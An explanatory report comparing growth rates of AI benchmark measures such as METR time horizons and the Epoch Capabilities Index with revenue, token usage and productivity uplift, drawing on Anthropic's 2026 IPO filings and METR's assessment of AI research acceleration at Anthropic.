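# AI progress measured by benchmarks compared with revenue, usage and productivity gains

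## Comparing growth rates of different things

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score AI systems. Some benchmark trends are steep. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of software task that leading systems can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In a series that begins with models from 2019, that length doubled every 196 days. Other measures include AI developers' revenue, the amount of text their models process, official surveys of whether firms use AI, and economists' studies of how long workers take with and without it. If AI ability doubles every few months, should these figures double as quickly?

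Slower growth in revenue, usage or productivity than in benchmark scores does not prove that benchmarks exaggerate AI progress. These measures have different units, some have ceilings, and one important index has no natural zero. Their growth rates can therefore differ even when they all reflect the same progress, and they can also match by coincidence.

### What each measure counts

A raw benchmark score is the share of tasks that a system gets right. Each benchmark gives only a short series of scores. According to the research institute Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best systems score too close to 100% for the test to distinguish between them. Researchers then write a harder test, whose scores do not continue the old series. A system can also score high and have little practical use. According to the essay *Finally, A Way to Measure AI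 Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, language models had passed human scores on a reading-comprehension benchmark by 2018 but were still useless for most tasks.

METR gets around saturation by placing all its tasks on one scale of human working time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages their successful times. For each AI system, it then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, and the AI system usually finishes them several times faster than the human. The tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check, and the human timings resemble those of a new hire who lacks background, so an eight-hour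 horizon represents much less than a day of an experienced employee's work.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is another way to measure progress over a long period. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into one score per model, using results from models tested on several benchmarks to work out which benchmarks are harder.

Revenue measures what customers pay, and companies report it in two ways. Recognized revenue is what a company books for a past period under accounting rules. A run rate is revenue from a short recent period, often one month, scaled up to a full year, so at a fast-growing company it is much higher than the revenue in the last annual accounts. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) warns that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and its rival OpenAI may not measure revenue the same way. Anthropic's October 26, 2026 filing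 for a stock-market listing gave recognized revenue and left the run-rate figure blank, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026).

Tokens, each about a short word or part of one, are the units developers use to count and bill for the text their models read and write. Outlook Business' *Claude Maker Anthropic Files For IPO, Reveals $417 Bn Commitments* (2026) reports from the filing that much of Anthropic's income depends on customers' consumption rather than on long-term contracts. Where customers pay by the token, revenue is the number of tokens multiplied by the average price, so the growth factors multiply too. If use rises ninefold in a year while the average price falls to a third, revenue triples, and growth for that year could correctly be reported as 9x in usage or 3x in revenue.

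Adoption is the share of firms or people who use AI at all. It cannot exceed 100%, and it does not change when existing users do more, even though that growth can be large. Net revenue retention compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier. Anthropic's was about 900% in September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Firm Anthropic Files for IPO Following Sharp Revenue Growth Surge* (2026), which means those customers were spending roughly nine times as much. Counts of large customers do not isolate adoption either. Kahawatungu reports that the number of Anthropic customers worth at least $100,000 rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in a year, but the count also rises when an existing customer's spending passes that threshold.

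Uplift is how many times faster a person or team does the same work with AI than without it, so 1.2x means 20% more work per hour. It is the closest of the five measures to what economists mean by productivity, but the hardest to observe, because nobody sees the same person do the same task both ways.

### Converting growth into doubling times

Some sources give growth as a factor a year, the number that multiplies a quantity over twelve months, and others give a doubling time. Suppose a quantity grows steadily by a factor *g* a year. After *t* months it has grown by *g* to the power *t*/12. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for *t* gives

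doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln(factor a year)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The top of the fraction is always about 8.32. For a factor of 3, ln 3 is about 1.10, and the doubling time comes to 7.6 months.

| Factor a year | Doubling time | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.35x | about 28 months | 2.5x |
| 2x | 12 months | 8x |
| 3x | about 7.6 months | 27x |
| 10x | about 3.6 months | 1,000x |

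Doubling times make fast series look more alike than they are. Increasing growth from 3x to 10x a year only halves the doubling time, yet after three years the faster series has grown 37 times as much. A doubling time of *d* months corresponds to annual growth by a factor of 2 to the power 12/*d*. METR's 196 days correspond to about 3.6x a year, but the seven months to which METR rounds that figure would give only 3.3x, so small differences between published rates may be due only to rounding.

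The conversion assumes steady growth, so it is risky to apply to short periods. Anthropic's reported run rate rose sevenfold in the first seven months of 2026, based on Axios' figures. That is equivalent to 28x a year, or a doubling every two and a half months, though nobody had observed a full year of growth at that pace. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) puts recognized revenue for the first half of 2026 at about 14 times that of the first half of 2025, which is a doubling every 3.2 months. Both calculations are correct, but they cover different periods.

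### Levels, growth rates and scales without a zero

A growth rate does not show how large a quantity is. Anthropic's revenue grew at similar rates in 2024 (9.4x) and 2025 (11.9x), but it rose by $345 million in the first year and $4.2 billion in the second.

For the same reason, an error that shifts every measurement by the same proportion does not affect the growth rate. Suppose that ordinary office work is much harder for AI than METR's tidy tasks, so that the true horizon in an office is an eighth of the published one. Office work would then be three doublings behind, but its horizon would still double as often. METR did find similar exponential trends in other domains, at different absolute levels. A critic can therefore be right that test results overstate present usefulness without showing anything about the speed of progress. An error that grows over time does distort the growth rate.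 If developers tune their systems to the tests a little more each year, the measured rate will exceed the true one, and Epoch AI concedes that developers can optimize for particular benchmarks in this way.

Growth can be meaningfully expressed as a factor per year only for a quantity with a natural zero, such as dollars or the minutes of a time horizon. The ECI has no natural zero. Epoch AI chose its scale for convenience, setting the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In Epoch AI's data, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which is a 9% increase from 150. If Epoch AI had set the same two models at 30 and 50, the same progress would be a 28% increase from 50. These percentages are meaningless, so the ECI's growth has to be stated in points. It can then be compared with other growth in points, such as the 6 points a year that Epoch AI finds for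 models without the step-by-step "reasoning" that OpenAI's o1 models introduced.

When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year corresponds to 2.8 doublings, or about a 7x increase in the time horizon each year. Linear growth in the ECI and exponential growth in the time horizon may therefore reflect the same progress measured on two scales. The even spacing of ECI points comes from the statistical model that Epoch AI fits to benchmark scores. There is no general reason to expect revenue to be proportional to either ECI points or hours of task length.

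### The arithmetic of uplift

Trials of AI at work usually report a change in task time. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) divide the average time with AI allowed by the average time without it and subtract 1. They call this change "speedup", which they admit in a footnote is "a mild abuse of language". If *S* is the change in time, uplift is 1/(1 + *S*). The experienced programmers in their trial took 19% longer with AI, which is an uplift of 1/1.19, or 0.84x. In a follow-up that METR (2026) published in February, programmers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, which is 1/0.82, or 1.22x. The confidence interval runs from 38% less time to 9% more, or from 1.61x to 0.92x. The two measures barely differ for small effects but differ greatly for large ones. For example, 80%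 less time is an uplift of 5x.

Output counts are a poor proxy for uplift. The same paper points out that programmers using AI may write wordier code or split one job into several, which raises the count without any more work getting done. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but Kwa (2026) notes that this does not mean they did eight times as much research, since coding is only part of a researcher's job.

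The measured uplift also depends on which tasks count as "the same work", because people change what they do once AI makes some tasks faster. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests (proposed code changes), at one hour each. AI then halves the time for a pull request, and the engineer produces four documents and eight pull requests a day. The old list of tasks would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.33x. The new list would have taken twelve hours without AI, an uplift of 1.5x. The gain in the value of the day's work lies in between, at 1.41x if value is the square root of documents times pull requests. In METR's more extreme case, where AI cuts a five-hour pull request to one hour, the uplift is 1.67x on the old tasks and 3x on the new tasks, and the gain in value is 2.24x.

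*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out the model behind this ordering, in which a person divides limited time among tasks to get the most value. METR adds that the ordering can reverse when people misjudge where AI helps them. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers reported a median gain of 3x in speed but only 1.4x to 2x in value.

The doubling time of uplift should be calculated from uplift minus 1, because an AI system that makes no difference has an uplift of 1x. A rise from 1.05x to 1.10x increases uplift by only about 5% but doubles the benefit. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses uplift minus 1 because it can start near zero and double many times. In August 2026 the group cited surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their coding uplift at 1.25x and, seven months later, at 4x. Uplift minus 1 rose from 0.25 to 3, a twelvefold increase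 that implies a doubling time of about two months. The same calculation on uplift itself would give more than four months.

The group thinks the employees probably overestimate their gains, but if they overstate uplift minus 1 by the same factor each time, the doubling time is still correct. The method is unreliable for small effects, because an error of 0.05 hardly matters at 4x but can erase the whole gain at 1.05x. It fails below 1x, where uplift minus 1 is negative, because a quantity that goes from −0.16 to +0.22 has no doubling time.

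### Confirming, lagging or contradicting

Economic figures can confirm the benchmark trend without growing at the same rate. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each doubling of the time horizon raises what customers pay by 40%. With the horizon growing 3.6x a year, revenue would grow about 1.9x a year and double every 13 months, half as often as the horizon, even though its growth depended entirely on the horizon. Equal growth rates also aren't enough to confirm the trend. If no model improved for a year and the number of customers tripled, revenue would triple through diffusion alone, the spread of existing technology to more users, and its growth would still match a benchmark trend of 3x a year.

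An economic series should therefore count as confirming the benchmark growth rates only if it keeps growing after adjusting for new users and price changes, and if it speeds up or slows down when the benchmarks do. The best single test would compare successive AI systems on the same kind of work with the same kind of worker. If higher-scoring systems raise productivity more under those conditions, wider adoption cannot explain the difference.

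A series that follows steady exponential growth with a fixed delay has the same doubling time but a lower level. For example, if the doubling time is seven months and the delay is fourteen, the series grows just as fast but stands at a quarter of the level it would have without the delay. If economic measures keep growing more slowly than test results year after year, either the delay is lengthening or each gain in test results brings a smaller economic gain. Anyone who claims a lag should state its length and a date by which the effect should appear, with early adopters showing it first, because without a date the claim is compatible with any result.

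Slow growth in adoption or productivity does not by itself contradict the benchmark rates. Adoption that has reached 60%, for example, cannot double, however capable the models become. The figures would contradict the benchmark rates if uplift minus 1 stayed flat or fell over several generations of systems whose scores rose. This would have to happen in the kind of work that the benchmarks sample, among people who have had time to learn the tools. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so weak productivity growth in hospitals would not qualify. A clear contradiction would refute the inference from scores to useful work, but it would not show that the scores themselves are wrong.

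Some evidence will support none of these verdicts. An interval from 0.92x to 1.61x is compatible with a small loss or a large gain, and this one is probably too low because of a selection effect, a bias that arises when the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. METR reports that some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the study is missing the people who expect the most from it.

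## How fast benchmark results have risen

### From task times to a time horizon

METR's first paper on time horizons, from March 2025, covered 170 tasks and 13 models, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025). The oldest model, GPT-2, failed every task that took people more than a minute. The newest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. No existing benchmark was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so METR combined three sets of tasks. One set has 66 small steps that take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds, and another, RE-Bench, has problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours, according to *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*.

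The curve that METR fits to each model's results amounts to

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the human completion time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. It reaches 80% where (*t*/*h*)^*k* equals 1/4, which is always at a shorter task. In February 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 14.5 hours at 50% and 63 minutes at 80%, which makes *k* about 0.53. A model with a horizon of nearly two working days would therefore still fail about one in five tasks of an hour's length.

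Such a flat curve makes long horizons hard to measure. This one predicts success on 58% of eight-hour tasks. If the model had solved 63% of them, with the same *k*, its horizon would have been about 22 hours. The estimates also depend on modelling choices. A correction METR made in March 2026 lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, and Opus 4.6 is now estimated at about 12 hours. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and gives the horizon of the stronger Claude Mythos Preview only as "at least 16 hours". The series is therefore of little use for the best models since the spring of 2026.

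### Why the doubling times differ

METR's original paper estimated one doubling every seven months between 2019 and 2025. It also raised the possibility of a doubling every three to five months since 2024, but the essay *METR Time Horizons* notes that this rested on only six data points. In January 2026 METR published Time Horizon 1.1, a revised set of tasks that added more long ones and removed some flawed ones. The 196-day doubling time for the whole series comes from this version, which also gives doubling times of 131 days for models since 2023 (6.9x a year) and 89 days for models since 2024 (17x a year).

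All three come from the same table of scores. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. If growth sped up partway through, a line that starts in 2019 averages the slow years with the fast ones. A line that starts in 2024 avoids this but is based on fewer models, so one strong release near the end can make it noticeably steeper.

The revised tasks also lowered the starting point. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of nine minutes under the old set and has one of four minutes under the new set, which adds more than one doubling to the growth that follows. The March correction reduced measured growth, but by much less. Lowering the last value by 20% removes about a third of a doubling, which over two years would lengthen an 89-day doubling time to roughly 93 days.

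Forecasts depend heavily on the period used to estimate the doubling time. Infobae reports that METR originally projected models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Reaching 167 hours would take 7.4 doublings from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes in February 2025. If the horizon doubles every seven months, models would get there in mid-2029, and if it doubles every 89 days, in December 2026. METR's current tasks can't be used to determine which forecast is right, because 167 hours is ten times the longest horizon they can measure.

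Later estimates fall between these rates. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, calculated 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). Anthropic's figure in June was roughly four months. Doubling every four months means growing 8x a year, less than half the annual growth from doubling every 89 days.

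The faster pace may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) makes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. Developers can expand this kind of training very quickly only while it is a small share of that spending.

### The Epoch index and the test for acceleration

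The ECI does not require human timings for ever longer tasks, so it continues past the point where METR's series becomes unreliable. Epoch AI estimates that the index rose about 15 points a year from April 2024 to the end of 2025, about 90% faster than before April 2024. That is close to the 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later, in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. A rate of 14 points a year corresponds to time horizons doubling about every 4.3 months, in line with the later readings of METR's data.

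Comparing two models gives only a rough check, because each score is uncertain. In Epoch AI's table, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 134, with a range from 130 to 139, which spans more than seven months of progress at the current pace.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tests whether progress has sped up on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index made from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index made from WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning programming. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date. They fitted each curve to the early data only, checked how well it predicted the next six months of scores, then added the next observation and repeated the process. This method penalizes complicated curves that fit past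 data but predict poorly. In one version of the data, they also filled in values between releases so that more frequent releases would not by themselves look like faster progress.

Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. The best predictor across those three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several accelerating curves predicted individual measures about as well. The two straight lines imply a single change in 2024 followed by steady progress, whereas an exponential or hyperbolic curve through ECI scores implies progress that keeps getting faster. Epoch AI's data could not rule out either pattern.

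WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. This result is weak evidence against acceleration, because the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The agreement among the other three is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer automatically and developers have deliberately trained their models to improve.

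### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outside researchers normally see only the models that companies release. Anthropic gave METR wider access from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. METR did not ask to test the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's scores.

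The AECI is Anthropic's own version of the ECI and includes internal benchmarks. METR estimates that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, one year would bring about as much progress as two years did before.

Doubling the pace of exponential growth squares the annual growth factor. If a time horizon doubled every eight months, it would grow 2.8x a year. At twice that pace, it would double every four months and grow 8x a year. Revenue that only doubled in a year would grow far less.

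The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models or statistical assumptions. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks varies, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

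METR repeated the calculation with models from all developers and got 1.4 times the earlier rate. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration is an error. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 would also exaggerate the change, even if every score were correct.

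Much of the evidence for a lasting change comes from models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express reports that the assessment included three recent ones, which finished training between July and October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his newsletter, thezvi, that the results of the released models alone could also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged trend. That explanation is hard to maintain once the unreleased models are included, because their results continue the faster climb.

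A single jump can greatly distort such an estimate, as Anthropic's spring figures show. In April, when Mythos Preview was the newest model, Anthropic fitted one line up to Claude Opus 4.5 and another from there on, and the pace rose by a factor of 1.86, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. When it moved the break one model later, to Opus 4.6, the pace after the break was 67.4 points a year, more than four times the pace before it. Mythos Preview had scored nearly six points above the old trend line, but the next release, Opus 4.7, scored only one point above it.

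The speed-up estimates in the system cards that Anthropic publishes with its models moved towards METR's estimate during the autumn. According to thezvi, Anthropic reported a speed-up of 1.5x or more in the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7x in the card for a Haiku model. Adding the newest internal models raised the figure to METR's 1.9x. These estimates all draw on Anthropic's own data, so they do not independently confirm each other, but METR's reading suggests that the company had not been exaggerating.

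Anthropic's public risk report of August said that AI had sped up research significantly, but by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher value plausible, while METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of July 15 had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

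The factor of 2 matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and requires that automation plausibly explain the difference. Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see it in full, believes Anthropic already has.

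Based on more evidence than the AECI alone, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. On the simplest reading, a pace of 2x would have been about 1.2x without AI's help.

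That 80% is the least certain number in the assessment. METR thinks other factors played a large role in late 2025, Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share of the speed-up, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause. Employees reported being about 12 times as productive with the best internal model, but METR treated those answers as very loose evidence. AI still helped mostly by assisting researchers, and METR understood that it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

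Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR saw no convincing sign of a bottleneck that would slow progress within twelve months, but its view changed several times as more data came in. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argues that the details would have shown other developers how to go faster.

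METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

### Rates for comparison

These rates apply to well-specified tasks, mostly in software and mathematics, and may not hold for other work. Anthropic's internal benchmarks are approaching saturation, which would make further progress look slower than it is.

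| Measure | Period | Published rate | Factor a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 50% time horizon | Since 2019 | Doubles every 196 days | 3.6x |
| METR, 50% time horizon | Since 2023 | Doubles every 131 days | 6.9x |
| METR, 50% time horizon | Since 2024 | Doubles every 89 days | 17x |
| UK AI Security Institute, 80% time horizon | Reading of May 2026 | Doubles every 4.2 months | 7.2x |
| Epoch AI, ECI of the best model | Since September 2024 | 14 points a year | None (about 7x if converted to time horizon) |
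| METR, AECI of Anthropic's models | Since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier pace (1.5 to 2.8) | None |

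## What the developers' accounts show about revenue growth

### Anthropic's quarterly revenue

Anthropic has published more about its revenue than its rivals have, because it had to disclose its accounts before selling shares to the public. According to Financial Express, the October 26 filing shows revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. The year-on-year growth factor rose steadily, from 9.4x in 2024 to 11.9x in 2025 and 14x in the first half of 2026, but growth was very uneven from quarter to quarter.

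Anthropic's October filing covered the period through June, and an amendment on November 2 added the third quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $16,956 million for July to September, up from $11,555 million in the second quarter and $1,382 million in the third quarter of 2025. Press reports in October had put third-quarter revenue slightly lower, at $16.8 billion. Subtracting the reported quarterly figures from the annual and half-year totals gives revenue for the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026.

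| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Equivalent factor a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $1.4 billion | | |
| Q4 2025 | $2.0 billion | 48% | 4.8x |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7 billion | 132% | 29x |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% | 35x |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% | 4.6x |

The growth rates for 2026 come from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation*. The last column shows each quarter's growth raised to the fourth power, which assumes that growth continues at the same pace for a year.

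News coverage of the amendment focused on the fall in quarterly revenue growth from 144% to 47%. The latest rate is almost exactly that of late 2025, so the third quarter can also be read as a return to the earlier pace after six months of faster growth. Year-over-year comparisons still include those six months, so third-quarter revenue was 12x its level a year earlier, whereas four quarters of growth at the latest rate would give only 4.6x.

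You and Bye (2026) had suggested such a burst in August, before the third-quarter results, in *An update on AI's most important number*, written for Epoch AI. They noted that growth took off after coding agents (AI systems that write and run code with little supervision) became good enough for wide use, around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. OpenAI's revenue had jumped similarly after it launched ChatGPT, from a reported $28 million in 2022 to an annualized $1 billion in 2023, before growth slowed to 3x in 2024. On this account, revenue surges when a product becomes useful enough, and it may surge again at the next such threshold.

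The quarterly figures for 2026 are unaudited. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. These customers probably include other AI developers who trained their own models on Claude's answers. Removing 7% of revenue from the first half of 2026, and none from 2025, would lower growth from 14x to 13x.

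### How a run rate differs from recognized revenue

Most published figures for AI revenue are run rates. In a second amendment on November 10, Anthropic disclosed a run rate of about $81 billion as of October 31. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, explains that Anthropic multiplies consumption fees from the latest 28 days by 13 and adds monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12. If customers used $5 billion worth of Claude in 28 days and paid $500 million in monthly subscriptions, the run rate would be $65 billion plus $6 billion, or $71 billion. The split in this example is invented, but Ehsan calculates the same total for September 30.

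On that date, there were four correct figures for Anthropic's annual revenue. It had brought in $4.59 billion in its last full calendar year and about $35 billion in the previous twelve months. Multiplying the latest quarter's revenue by four gave $67.8 billion, and the run rate was $71 billion. The largest figure is more than 15 times the smallest.

The size of the gap depends on how fast the company grows. If revenue grows steadily by a factor *g* over some period, then

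rate at the end of the period / average rate over the period = ln *g* / (1 − 1/*g*)

For a company growing 3x a year, the run rate is 1.65 times the revenue of the past twelve months, and for one growing 12x a year it is 2.7 times. This ratio stays the same while growth is steady, so run rate and recognized revenue grow by the same factor. When growth speeds up or slows down, the run rate shows the change first.

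Nobody outside Anthropic has verified its run rate, but it can be checked against the company's accounts. Fortune (2026) put the run rate at $47 billion in May, the middle month of the second quarter. Recognized revenue for that quarter, multiplied by four, was $46.2 billion.

The same formula shows that Anthropic's growth slowed during the third quarter. Steady growth of 47% over the quarter would have produced a run rate of about $82 billion at the end of September, but the actual run rate was $71 billion. The 47% is the increase from the second quarter's average to the third quarter's, so some of that growth had already happened by July.

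Monthly figures suggest the same thing. Press reports put Anthropic's run rate at $65 billion at the end of July, which implies it rose only 9% over the next two months, a pace of 1.7x a year. In October it rose 14%, a pace of 4.9x a year. Over all three months, the pace was 2.4x a year. The July figure may have been calculated differently from the later ones, and Ehsan cautions that one strong month can inflate a number based on 28 days of use. October's rise suggests that the weakest period had passed, but Anthropic warns investors that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply.

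### How the two companies record cloud sales

Many customers buy Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, the cloud provider bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Anthropic books the customer's full payment as revenue, which accountants call gross booking, while OpenAI books only the share it receives from the cloud provider, which they call net booking (You and Bye). If a customer pays $100 and the provider keeps $30, gross booking gives revenue of $100 and a cost of $30, while net booking gives revenue of $70, so the profit is the same under both methods.

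US accounting rules allow either method, depending on who controls the service before the customer receives it. A developer that sells its own service through someone else's marketplace records the full price. If it instead supplies a model for a service that a cloud provider sells as its own, it records what the provider pays it. Two companies with different contracts can therefore report different revenue for the same use of similar models.

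Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of how much its reported growth depends on counting revenue before partner fees are subtracted. Sales through cloud marketplaces made up 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and its fees to cloud providers and other sales partners were $2.7 billion higher than a year earlier. Subtracting that increase reduces half-year revenue by a sixth, from $16.3 billion to about $13.6 billion. The fees in the first half of 2025 were at most $120 million, Anthropic's entire spending on sales, marketing and partnerships. If Anthropic booked revenue net of these fees, growth between the two half-years would have been 12x to 13x instead of 14x.

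Gross booking therefore affects the comparison between the two companies much more than it affects Anthropic's growth rate. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $7 billion higher than OpenAI's. If Anthropic's fees took the same share of its revenue as in the first half, net booking would have cut that lead to roughly $4 billion.

### OpenAI and the combined series

OpenAI has not listed its shares, and its figures come from company statements and unnamed sources. Its revenue run rate was roughly $5.5 billion in December 2024 and $10 billion in June 2025, according to Newsmax's *Anthropic Aims to Nearly Triple Revenue in 2026* (2025). You and Bye put it at $13 billion in August 2025 and over $40 billion a year later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* cites a person familiar with the accounts for the third quarter of 2026, when revenue reached $10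 billion, up nearly 50% from the second quarter and nearly threefold from a year earlier.

Reports disagree about OpenAI's run rate at the end of September. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put annual recurring revenue close to $70 billion, citing people familiar with the finances. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* reports that the company told its investors the figure was roughly $50 billion. The lower number fits the quarterly revenue better. Ten billion dollars a quarter is $40 billion a year, and if revenue grew steadily by 50% over the quarter, the run rate at the end would be about $49 billion. A figure of $70 billion would require a surge in the last weeks of September or a broader definition, such as one that counts signed contracts before customers start paying.

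The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is a better measure of the industry's growth than either company's revenue alone, because a customer who moves spending from OpenAI to Anthropic adds to Anthropic's revenue but not to the industry's. In an extreme case, a company with $1 billion of revenue could grow fivefold by taking $4 billion from a rival with $9 billion, while their combined revenue stayed at $10 billion.

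| Date | Anthropic's run rate | OpenAI's run rate | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $1 billion | $5.5 billion | $6.5 billion |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | $21 billion | $30 billion |
| July–August 2026 | $65 billion | $40 billion | $105 billion |
| End of September 2026 | $71 billion | $50 billion (or $70 billion) | $121 billion (or $141 billion) |

You and Bye calculate that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.1x in 2024 and 4.7x in 2025. By August 2026 it had grown another 3.5x, equivalent to 7.5x over a full year. Between the end of 2025 and August, Anthropic grew 7.2x and OpenAI 1.9x. (OpenAI's revenue at the end of 2025 is calculated by subtracting Anthropic's from the combined total.) The combined growth factor is the average of the two, weighted by each company's share of revenue at the end of 2025. Anthropic's share was only 30% then, so its growth counts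 for less than it would if weighted by its larger August share.

Recognized revenue gives a similar result. The two companies had combined recognized revenue of about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 5.6x as much as a year earlier, although Anthropic alone grew 12x. Gross booking slightly overstates combined growth because Anthropic's share has risen. If Anthropic's August revenue were a sixth lower, combined growth since the end of 2025 would be 3.1x to 3.3x instead of 3.5x.

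The combined series also leaves out the rest of the industry. You and Bye cite an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that revenue from all generative AI was running at about $175 billion a year in June 2026. The estimate removes double counting, which occurs when, for example, a software company pays Anthropic for tokens and then charges its own customers for a product that uses them. If OpenAI and Anthropic are also taking business from the remaining companies, even their combined growth overstates the industry's.

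### Why Anthropic's growth slowed

Price cuts explain little of the slowdown. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without that reduction, growth would have been 52%, still far below 144%. The cuts reduced revenue by even less if they also led customers to use the models more.

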